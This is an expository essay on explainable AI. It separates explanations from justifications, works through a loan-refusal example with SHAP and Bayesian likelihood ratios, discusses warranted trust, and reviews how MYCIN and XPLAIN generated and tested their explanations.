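# Justification and Trust in Explainable AI

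## Explanation, justification and trust: what the terms mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It has roots in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and it revived in the 2010s, when banks, employers and hospitals began to use machine learning models too complex for anyone to read directly. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for techniques that would produce systems people could understand and trust. An explanation may be meant for the professional who works with the system, such as a loan officer or a doctor, or for the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about.

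A decision subject who asks "why?" may be asking how the system arrived at its answer or what makes the answer right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, reports a remark by the computer scientist Ed Felten that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to hear how its workings fit a legal or moral code.

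### Explanation and justification

The usual distinction between explanation and justification goes back to a short survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. They write that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is a good one, but "may or may not do so ...". Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote the passage as a fair account of how many AI researchers think, while noting that the field has never agreed on definitions. Miller (2018) brought the distinction to a much wider readership in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications. Miller credits Biran and Cotton but shifts the emphasis slightly, saying that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily aiming to describe the actual decision process.

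An *explanation*, in the strict sense, is an account of how a system actually reached a decision. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision is good, whether or not the system used them. Sometimes the same text is both. For example, if a lender applies a single published rule that everybody thinks fair, stating the rule both explains the decision and justifies it.

An explanation is false if it misdescribes how the system reached its decision, however sensible it sounds. A justification can be sound even with no connection to that process, as long as its reasons are true and support the decision. *Faithfulness* is how closely the stated reasons match what produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing they seem to a person. People can judge plausibility from the text alone, but not faithfulness, because it depends on facts about the system that the text may misreport.

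A justification can be honest without describing what caused the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that nobody expects a judge to record which neurons fired during deliberation. Intuition or bias may have influenced the judge, but the written reasons cite facts and legal provisions. Górski applies a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they support it), and argues that someone refused a loan needs the latter.

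Writers who accept the distinction still disagree about what counts as a justification. The computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer say it must appeal to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, drop that condition and define justification by its aim of winning the recipient's reasoned agreement. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, reserve the word for the norms and values behind a system's deployment, as distinct from generated text that merely rationalises one output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply justification to the use of a model on a whole population and use a separate term, contestability, for challenging an individual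 decision. The level matters because a lender can have excellent reasons for using a scoring model but no good reason for turning down a particular applicant.

### A refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of answer with a credit case. A model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender refuses the loan whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, *t*. One applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model returns 0.8, which is above *t*, so the lender refuses the loan.

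*Feature attribution* is a method that gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known version, SHAP, splits the model's output f(x) into a base value and one term for each feature:

f(x) = base + income + defaults + job = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The base of 0.4 is the model's average output across the dataset, roughly what it would predict for an applicant with no known features. The other numbers come from a procedure borrowed from game theory. An analyst adds the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's contribution is its average change across the orders. Until a feature is added, the analyst fills in values from other applicants, so the contributions depend on the comparison group as well as on the applicant.

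An attribution of this sort is a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced after the decision, often with a separate method. LIME, another common technique, slightly varies the applicant's data, records the model's output for each variation, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights describe the original model only as far as the two agree for cases close to this applicant's. A lender could avoid this problem by scoring people with a weighted sum of income, credit history and defaults, because those weights would be the ones used to make the decision.

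The following justification of the same refusal is adapted from a reply that Tajouri and colleagues write for a lender. The lender's policy is to refuse loans whose instalments an applicant's income cannot safely cover, because such loans drive people into debt they cannot afford. The lender set its income requirement using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, to balance access to credit against responsible lending.

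The applicant learns from the attribution that the defaults weighed most, the low income came next and the steady job helped. This is enough to catch certain mistakes. If one of the defaults belongs to a stranger with the same name, the applicant knows that the error mattered. But the attribution does not include the threshold or the reason for setting it there. It is also a poor guide to what to do next. The 0.3 is an average over orderings, measured against a base of 0.4, so clearing the defaults would not necessarily lower the score to exactly 0.5. Nor does the attribution show whether people with two defaults *ought* to be refused. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that feature contributions do not automatically justify a decision legally or ethically. Górski considers numerical weights useless to a consumer.

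The justification gives a purpose and a rule that the applicant can dispute, for example by arguing that the policy is too strict or that a new permanent contract makes the instalments affordable. But it does not explain the score. It omits the defaults, which contributed most, so an applicant who relies on the letter and finds better-paid work may be refused again. The letter would also be just as plausible if the model had scored people by postcode. Tajouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company filters out job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the community, when the address may be a proxy for wealth or ethnicity.

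### What makes a decision "good"

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and "good" has at least three senses in this literature.

The plainest sense of *justified* is *correct*. Muralidharan and Savulescu build on this sense when they define algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Correctness is easy to check for some tasks. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, and an entomologist who doubts the label "spider" can count the legs. On one natural reading, a loan refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted, but the lender never finds out because it never made the loan.

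A decision can also be *best by the agent's own goals*. Knoks and Slavkovik explain this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The action that belongs to the best overall strategy for collecting that reward is the right one "for the agent", much as saving for retirement is right for a prudent person. Morality is a separate standard, and the two can conflict. Knoks and Slavkovik add that a system trained on human feedback, as is now common, has no real justification to offer beyond having maximised its reward. A decision that is best in this sense can still be incorrect. In the loan example, if the estimate of 0.8 is accurate, about four in five applicants like this one would default. Refusing all five may be the best policy for the lender, but it is the wrong answer for the one who would have repaid.

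Another sense is *acceptable to those affected*. For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification succeeds when its recipient can endorse the reasons through deliberation, even after losing out. Kolářová and Schmude argue that decision subjects look for this kind of justification because people read an automated decision as an expression of the aims of the institution behind it. For measurement, it matters whether "acceptable" means what people do accept or what they could reasonably accept, because a survey can establish only the first. An applicant may well put up with an indefensible refusal because the letter was courteous.

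Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, separates goals from social norms in a similar way. A self-driving car that chose a route for its few traffic lights can explain the choice by citing its goals. Someone who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital defends the driving by citing the norm that saving a life outranks traffic law. Langley calls the ability to follow society's norms and explain one's actions in terms of them "justified agency". Unlike Biran and Cotton, Langley insists that the reasons given be the real ones, not plausible rationalisations after the fact.

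In all three senses, a reason can be true and relevant but not settle the matter. Philosophers distinguish contributory considerations, which count for or against an action, from the overall verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who passes a drowning child on the way to a promised dinner with a friend. The promise is a real reason to keep walking, but it would be wrong to do so. Similarly, an applicant whose lender cites two real defaults in a letter cannot tell whether they justify the decision, because the letter doesn't show what else the lender should have weighed.

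### The running hypothesis, and what trust is

Much of the field assumes what Miller calls the "running hypothesis": if developers build systems whose workings are visible or explained, people will find it easier to "understand and therefore trust" them. Developers have commercial as well as ethical reasons to want such explanations. Miller cites evidence that people make little or no use of many AI applications because of ethical concerns and a lack of trust.

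That sentence contains two steps, from explanation to understanding and from understanding to trust, and the second is less certain than the word "therefore" suggests. Someone who comes to understand a bad system should trust it less. A justification may also skip the first step, since good reasons can persuade a person without conveying how the system works. Miller himself acknowledges this use of explanation for persuasion. Mueller and colleagues allow persuasion as a goal, but only as a consequence of understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

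To test the hypothesis, researchers have to distinguish several things that ordinary speech often conflates. *Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will do what they count on it to do, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Either can occur without the other. A loan officer under time pressure may follow a system they distrust, while another may say in a survey that they trust the system but repeatedly overrule it.

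*Overreliance* means following advice when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without justifications, the officer follows 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With justifications, the officer follows 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Reliance rises from 70 cases to 94, and the officer's correct decisions rise from 70 to 78 because the system is right most of the time. But overreliance also rises, from half of the wrong recommendations to nine-tenths of them, and the officer becomes worse at telling good advice from bad. A study that reported only trust, or only final accuracy, would make the justifications look like a success.

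*Trustworthiness* is whether a system deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it. For a predictive model, this depends largely on reliability, and Huang and Grote describe how developers establish it. They hold back part of the known data, measure the model's errors on that part, and use the result to estimate its errors in use. The estimate is good if the held-back sample is large enough and new cases resemble the old ones. It can be badly wrong if the population changes or the model has learned a misleading pattern. Developers can compile this track record over many cases without examining the model's inner workings or explaining any single decision. Trustworthiness also requires more than reliability, since a system can predict well and still treat people unfairly.

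### What kinds of evidence there are

Conceptual analysis can establish what must be true for a justification to give someone a reason to trust a decision, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments in which people rate justifications show whether readers find the reasons convincing. To test whether the reasons also help people tell right advice from wrong, experimenters must deliberately include wrong advice and record which advice is wrong.

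Faithfulness has to be tested on the system. With the loan model, one could raise the applicant's income, leave the two defaults in place and see whether the model still refuses the loan. If it does, the letter about affordability left out a sufficient reason for the refusal. Meta-analyses pool many experiments to give a more stable estimate of an average effect, but the estimate covers only what the original studies measured, so pooling questionnaires gives an estimate of attitudes. Statutes, court rulings and interviews with decision subjects provide evidence about what people are owed when a decision goes against them. This question is partly independent of the others, because a lender might owe an applicant a justification even if reading it made nobody better at spotting a wrong refusal.

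## Conceptual analysis: when a justification gives reason to trust a decision

Miller points out that people explain things to persuade or assign blame, among other purposes, as well as to inform. If an AI system's explanation is meant to generate trust, Miller argues, persuading the user that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. A less likely explanation might even serve better than a likelier one if it convinces the user and leads them to act well. In such cases, the explainer wants trust, while the user wants to understand the decision.

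The difference can be harmless. A doctor may tell a patient a simplified story about how antibiotics work so that the patient finishes the course, and the patient benefits from believing it. But the doctor already knows that the drug is the right one. Someone who reads a justification for an AI system's decision usually doesn't know whether the decision is good, and reads the justification partly to find out. Persuasiveness helps that reader only if the more persuasive justifications tend to accompany good decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Miller reports research in which people found explanations with fewer causes more believable, but a developer can shorten a list of causes without improving the decision.

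### Four combinations

A decision can be good or bad and its justification strong or weak, which makes four combinations. In the following cases, a lender refuses a loan, and the refusal is good, meaning correct, if the applicant would not have repaid.

- **Good decision, strong justification.** The instalments would take most of the applicant's income. The lender refuses and sets out the figures.
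- **Good decision, weak justification.** The lender refuses the same applicant but writes only that the algorithm returned a "no". Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare this kind of answer to a parent's "Because I said so", which is a mere appeal to authority.
- **Bad decision, weak justification.** The lender refuses someone who would have repaid, and gives as the reason that they filled in the form in capital letters.
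- **Bad decision, strong justification.** The lender refuses someone who would have repaid, because the model counted a stranger's defaults against them. The lender's letter describes a prudent policy on affordability and mentions the applicant's modest income. Nobody could guess from it that anything had gone wrong.

Whether a strong justification can accompany a bad decision depends on what "strong" means. If it means that the reasons given are true and settle the matter, the decision can't be bad, because those reasons would make it right. But if it means only that readers find the justification convincing, the decision can still be bad, and how often this happens is an empirical question. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a decision is right because its justification is convincing. That conclusion would follow only if the reasons were also true and settled the matter.

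### How far a convincing justification should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely a decision is to be good when its justification is convincing. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 800 are good, and readers find the justification convincing for 95% of the good ones. The answer then depends on how often readers are also convinced by the justifications for bad decisions. The table compares a system for which this happens 90% of the time with one for which it happens 30% of the time.

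| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions, either system (800) | 760 | 40 |
| Bad decisions, 90% system (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Bad decisions, 30% system (200) | 60 | 140 |

For the 90% system, the probability that a decision is good, given a convincing justification, is

P(good | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81

The reader could already put the probability at 80% before reading the justification, so the justification has added about one percentage point. For the 30% system, the same calculation gives 0.76 / 0.82, or about 93%.

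The two systems differ in their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a convincing justification when the decision is good divided by its probability when the decision is bad. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, for one system and 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, for the other. After seeing a convincing justification, a reader multiplies the odds that the decision is good by this ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 4.2 to 1 with the first system and 12.7 to 1 with the second. If the ratio is exactly 1, the justification leaves the odds unchanged, however well written it is.

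Poor justifications are informative too. With the 30% system, a poorly justified decision is good only 22% of the time (40 of 180 cases), so a loan officer has strong reason to overrule it. With the 90% system, such a decision is good 67% of the time, so an officer who overruled all of them would overrule two good decisions for each bad one.

Making justifications more persuasive can also make them less informative. Suppose the developers of the 30% system improve its prose until readers find the justification convincing for 99% of good decisions and 80% of bad ones. Readers would presumably rate the new version more highly, but a convincing justification would now imply only an 83% chance that the decision is good, down from 93%. The ratio can even fall below 1. For example, if a lender polishes only the refusal letters it expects applicants to contest, and those are mostly the mistaken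 refusals, a polished letter is evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

A reader can't work out any of these numbers from the justification alone. Two lenders could send the same refusal letter, word for word, but produce it differently. At the first, a program receives the application and the refusal and writes the best case it can for refusing. At the second, a program compares the instalments with the applicant's income and produces the letter only if the income is too low; otherwise, the file goes to a member of staff. The second lender's letter is much better evidence of a good decision, because a mistaken refusal would be less likely to lead to it.

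The ratio also depends on the reader, because a justification may convince one person and not another. A loan officer who recalculates the instalments will reject some bad justifications that a hurried colleague accepts, so the same system can have a ratio of 3 for the officer and close to 1 for the colleague. The kind of mistake also matters, because checking the arithmetic exposes a miscalculated instalment but not another person's defaults recorded in the applicant's file.

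A justification can therefore be strong evidence even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A mathematician may arrive at a theorem by a lucky guess, but readers who can check every step of the proof will very rarely accept a proof of something false. Justifications for decisions about loans, diagnoses and job applications are much harder to check, because readers can verify some of the stated facts but can seldom find out what the author left out.

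### Why bad decisions can come with convincing reasons

Critics of using justifications to build trust give several reasons to expect a ratio close to 1. In their history of expert systems, Mueller and colleagues describe how designers began to add justifications to the older printouts of rules. They warn that justifications can deceive, because a designer may write them to make the user believe a result instead of setting out the background knowledge behind it. Their example is an argument from authority, the statement that a system rests on the input of "the best physicians in the country". This may encourage hospitals to adopt the system, but it does not explain anything. When designers aim at trust or reliance in this way, users do not learn the system's strengths and limitations or form a working picture of how it operates.

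In the physicians example, the same sentence can accompany every recommendation the system makes, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for any single recommendation is exactly 1. If the sentence is true, it may still be a reason to start from a higher estimate of the system's accuracy, say 80% instead of 70%, but only once. A doctor who grew more confident each time the sentence appeared would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

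Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, make a similar complaint about their own field. Many researchers present a new explanation technique with heat maps, images in which colour marks the regions that supposedly mattered to the model. The maps look right because the coloured regions are the ones a person would look at. If researchers judge techniques by this standard, they will favour the ones that fit human intuition, whether or not those techniques fit the model. A map may then look reassuring even when the model relies on something else. Freiesleben and König call this a categorical mistake. Explanations, they write, "provide grounds to decide whether to trust the model", and researchers should not design them to compel trust. On this view a good explanation will sometimes produce distrust, a point they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and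 her co-authors.

Their most extreme example is an "explainer" that has access to only a single prediction from the model. It can only argue for whatever answer it receives. If the model had approved the loan, the program would have argued for approval, very likely just as fluently.

Babic and Cohen (2023) make a legal version of the argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. They object that post-hoc explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced only after the fact.

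Suppose that everyone a lender has refused had both an income under 1,000 euros and at least two defaults, and that nobody it accepted had either. The rules "refuse below 1,000 euros" and "refuse after two defaults" both reproduce all the decisions, so the lender could offer a refused applicant either one. But the rules imply different remedies, so at least one may lead the applicant to change the wrong thing. This is why Babic and Cohen deny that such explanations can guide action. The model may also have used neither rule, and in that sense the method is "insincere-by-design". This matters for blame, because whether people are right to resent a decision depends on why someone made it.

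The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts a talk in which Babic made the same point with a story about a parole hearing. A judge denies parole, and the court clerk says the reason is that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That reason may well fit every case on file, but it is only a pattern someone found in the outcomes afterwards. Babic added that the LIME method is unstable because new data can shift the boundary between the model's categories, which changes the explanation LIME gives.

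A decision can usually be justified in more than one way, which matters for trust because whoever supplies the justification can choose which one to give. The more accounts fit a decision, the easier it is to find one that sounds reasonable, and this is as true of bad decisions as of good ones. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that AI explanations are almost never unique, and that there are unlimited alternatives for explanations of the form "the answer would have been different if...".

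The critics disagree about what this means for the methods. Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and prefer an open choice between simple models that people can read and complex ones that are sometimes more accurate. Freiesleben and König are more forgiving. They say that each simple account describes one aspect of a complicated model and neglects others, so we should expect several accounts. They add that someone may be able to fool SHAP or LIME, but not every technique all the time. This is a fair defence of the methods when an auditor can run several of them, but it does little for an applicant who receives one letter with an explanation chosen by the lender.

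### Two conditions for warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) starts from the idea that people trust a system *to do something*, such as predict repayment correctly or treat ethnic groups alike. Jacovi et al. call this the contract. A person trusts the system if they believe that it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. In their view, there is no trust to measure without a risk.

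Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of an attractive interface. Firms with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if someone ruined its predictions, so this trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and Miller propose testing for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust a system, secretly making it much better or much worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted. This test is similar to the likelihood ratio, but it compares good and bad versions of a system rather than good and bad decisions by one system.

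One source of warranted trust is the system's reasoning, for which Jacovi and Miller set two conditions. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior ideas of what reasonable reasoning looks like. Neither condition is enough alone. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, but a layperson who doesn't know how a competent specialist would approach the problem cannot tell whether the tree is any good. Conversely, a letter explaining a loan decision may match a user's firm and sensible ideas about lending, but if it misdescribes the model, the user has learned that the letter's reasoning is acceptable and still knows nothing about the model's.

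When both conditions hold, the user can also discover that a system does not deserve trust. In one of the paper's examples, the user believes that a model should never base a decision on the number of commas in a text. Learning that a model does this gives the user a good reason to distrust it, and Jacovi and Miller count that as a success for explainable AI.

Explanations can be useful even when a model performs poorly overall. Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. The explanation doesn't improve the model's accuracy, but it gives the user some idea when to believe it. *Trust in a decision* can therefore rise for good reason while trust in the system stays low. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*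 (2023) cautions that a user's skill in judging trustworthiness does not make the AI itself more accurate or reliable. At best, that skill improves how people use the AI.

The two conditions leave a gap, because the user's ideas of what is reasonable may be wrong. A loan officer who believes that people from a certain district never repay will recognise the same prejudice in a model and approve of it. Jacovi and Miller partly close the gap by treating a prior idea as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, but in practice somebody has to know which ideas do. Mattioli and colleagues, who repeat the two conditions, add more generally that even in the best case, an explainable system is not necessarily trustworthy, and its use is not necessarily justifiable.

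Trust can also come from evidence outside the reasoning. Jacovi and Miller compare a doctor whom patients trust for citing respectable studies with one whom they trust for a long history of correct diagnoses. A model's equivalent of that history is its track record on held-back cases. Babic, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account, gives the example of prescription medicine. Most patients take a drug without knowing how it works, and the regulatory process reassures them. Evidence of this kind sets the starting figure of 80% in the calculation above.

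### Replies in defence of justifications

The requirement that users grasp a model's true reasoning is demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet in full for a large neural network. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli argues that it is also unnecessary, because simplified reasons are often enough to judge whether a decision is justified.

Zerilli, like Górski, starts from how people judge each other. When town councillors ban tall buildings, they state that they want to protect recreational facilities and believe the ban is necessary to do so, and residents can assess the decision on that basis. Zerilli borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that people can treat complex machines the same way, as if they had beliefs and goals, in order to predict what they will do. Someone who assumes that a chess program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can anticipate its moves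 far more easily than someone who studies its code. They can also judge its moves. If the program moved its knight because that move ranked above all the others, a competent player has enough information to decide whether the move was good.

Zerilli requires such an explanation to be brief enough for people to understand and to track the system's behaviour. An explanation tracks behaviour if people can use it to predict outputs, including outputs for new inputs, much better than by chance. For example, the creators of LIME used their method to show that an image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on snow, since most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in the background. The explanation "There was snow, so it must be a wolf" leaves out the network's millions of calculations, but it is enough for anyone who knows about wolves to dismiss the classification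 as unjustified, even when the animal really is a wolf.

This is a persuasive case against demanding a complete account of the machinery. It gives much less support to trusting a justification because it sounds good, since many justifications that sound good fail the requirement of prediction. For example, the two lending rules both fit the past refusals but disagree about an applicant with a low income and no defaults, so running that applicant through the model eliminates at least one of them. A letter-writing program that argues for whatever outcome it receives would fail at once, because nobody could use its arguments to predict the next outcome.

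Zerilli disagrees with Babic and Cohen mainly about reasons that predict well but are not the model's own. Suppose a model uses criminal history and age to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that named race would be somewhat misleading, because race is not an input. Zerilli still considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. This seems right for someone who must decide whether to rely on the scores, because it is important to know that they follow race. But it is not enough for an engineer who has to repair the model or a court that has to establish what the model used.

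Zerilli also concedes limits to the claim. A brief, predictive explanation lets someone who knows the field assess a decision, but the reasons must still be good by the field's standards, and sometimes nobody can tell whether they are. In one well-known case, a model linked asthma with *better* recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Doctors who know this can assess the model's advice. But other correlations have no known cause, and for these even a full and accurate statement of the model's reasons leaves the reader unable to tell whether the decision was justified.

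The weakest premise is Zerilli's claim that machine learning systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so people can safely assume good faith. This is reasonable for the systems the claim covers, which learn to predict from labelled examples, such as a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. But a justification can mislead even if the system has no motive to deceive. The lender may choose which justification to give, or developers may have trained the program that writes it on what readers like.

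Another reply appeals to fairness between people and machines, since the reasons people give may not have caused their decisions either. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human role should by default be held to the same standards as the human was. Besold and Uckelman agree that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, but observe that we do not generally accept these rationalisations as adequate explanations. In their view, an everyday explanation need not be strictly true, but it must at least approximate the truth. Freiesleben and König also grant that people fall short, but say this is no reason to accept the same from AI.

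A judge's written reasons carry weight partly because they are subject to outside checks. The losing side can appeal, other lawyers will quote the reasons in later cases, and people will notice if the judge reasons inconsistently. These checks make it harder to defend a bad ruling convincingly. If machines should meet human standards, they should face comparable checks, which a generated paragraph does not provide on its own.

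A more recent argument reverses the usual order of explanation and trust. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, contend that people sometimes need trust precisely because explanation has failed. They use "explanation" broadly, for giving someone reasons to accept a claim, so the argument covers justifications as well. In their model the explainer has a network of N concepts, and the listener already shares K of them. To explain a new idea, the explainer must find a shared concept and build a path from it. The explainer tries one concept at a time. If every concept in the network connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

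N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, of which the listener shares 9, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average. If the listener shares 99, ten are enough.

Each attempt to explain takes time, and each failure is evidence that further attempts will fail too. Suppose the explainer has 100 concepts to try and thinks it equally likely that the listener shares 50 of them or none. After one failed attempt, the probability that they share any falls from one half to one third, and after two it is about one fifth. It can soon be rational to give up, even if a few more attempts would have found a shared concept. Truong and colleagues assume that both parties are honest, rational and motivated and that they communicate perfectly. Explanation can fail even under these assumptions, and real conversations between people and AI systems are harder.

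If this is right, some good decisions will inevitably come with weak justifications, and users who insist on a convincing one will reject good advice. They could instead trust the adviser's competence or goodwill, but Truong and colleagues regard such trust as an inferior substitute, because people who accept a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it to new circumstances or pass it on properly. Their argument concerns cases in which nobody has managed to give a convincing justification, so trust must rest on something else, such as a track record. It does not support trusting a system because its justifications are convincing. They see a particular danger in large language models, which can generate compelling but spurious explanations. People who come to trust a model because of such explanations may later ask for fewer, which would make it harder for them to notice when the advice gets worse.

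## Systems that generate justifications and how their builders tested them

How much a justification should raise a reader's confidence depends on how the system produced it. Some systems use the rules, weights or plans behind a decision, while others receive only the case and the answer. Their builders have tested very different things, and few checked whether the justifications helped people catch mistakes.

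### MYCIN: printing the rules

Researchers at Stanford developed the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It used if-then rules, most of which included a number for the strength of the conclusion. For example, if an organism is round and has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory test), one rule's conclusion is that it is *Neisseria*, with strength 0.8. To settle a question, the program looked for rules that could answer it, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and prompted the doctor for facts as needed.

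Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the rule in use, in the programming language LISP, and that the group then realised an English version would be useful to doctors. In the mature system, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY. The program then looked up the current rule in a tree of its goals, which recorded the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It printed the rule as an English sentence, using a template for each of the 60 building blocks that made up the rules.

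In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists three facts it has already established about the organism and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for a particular family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal that requires the category. The command HOW works in the other direction and shows where an established fact came from, which is sometimes just the doctor's own answer ("You said so").

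Such a trace is an explanation in the strict sense, because the rules it prints are the ones that produced the conclusion. But it justifies the conclusion only to someone who already accepts the rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, says he discovered this when he tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program contained no record of this reason, so it could only repeat the rule to a student who asked. Clancey also notes that the numbers attached to the rules generally mixed probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis, so a doctor who took 0.8 to mean an 80% chance would often have been mistaken.

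When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. So the missing reasons were not simply an oversight by the programmers.

MYCIN's builders tested its advice without its explanations. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result is direct evidence of trustworthiness that doesn't depend on how well the program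 could justify its advice.

The main evidence for the explanations was a survey of what doctors wanted. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing. Still, the ranking makes sense if doctors expected any program to make mistakes and wanted to spot them. The survey could not show whether MYCIN's explanations would have let them do so.

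The builders had other purposes too. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists acceptance and persuasion alongside understanding, debugging and education. It argues that people who see how a system handles several test cases and find the process reasonable will be more likely to trust it on new ones. This argument is an early version of Miller's "running hypothesis".

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons behind the rules

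Swartout (1983) designed *XPLAIN* to supply the reasons that programs like MYCIN lacked. He tested it on the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, and too much calcium or too little potassium in the blood makes it more dangerous.

The original program could describe its own code. When a user asked how it dealt with calcium, it replied that above a level of 10 it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that such replies often describe record-keeping and leave out the medical reason for reducing the dose. The programmer knew that reason but didn't need to include it for the program to run.

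XPLAIN was a program that wrote the advisor and saved its working. It drew on two stores of knowledge:

- The *domain model* held medical facts, for example that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm.
- The *domain principles* held general methods. One stated that if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

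XPLAIN broke the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals. When it reached "anticipate toxicity", it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote code for each. If a doctor later asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, an English generator traced back through the saved steps to explain that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's pacing, which can bring on the dangerous rhythm, so the system lowers the dose when potassium is low.

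There is good reason to think this justification is faithful, because the facts it cites produced the code. However, it supports only the direction of the adjustment, not its size. In one of Swartout's examples, a calcium level of 13 exceeds a threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and recommends 0.20. The older program used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75. The explanation about the heart's pacing fits both programs equally well and would also fit a factor of 0.99, so a doctor could agree with all of it and still give a dangerous dose.

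Swartout did not run a formal test with users. In 1979 medical students and junior doctors had tried the older program, and their spoken questions showed that they wanted justifications as well as descriptions of method. But nobody measured whether doctors who read XPLAIN's justifications chose better doses.

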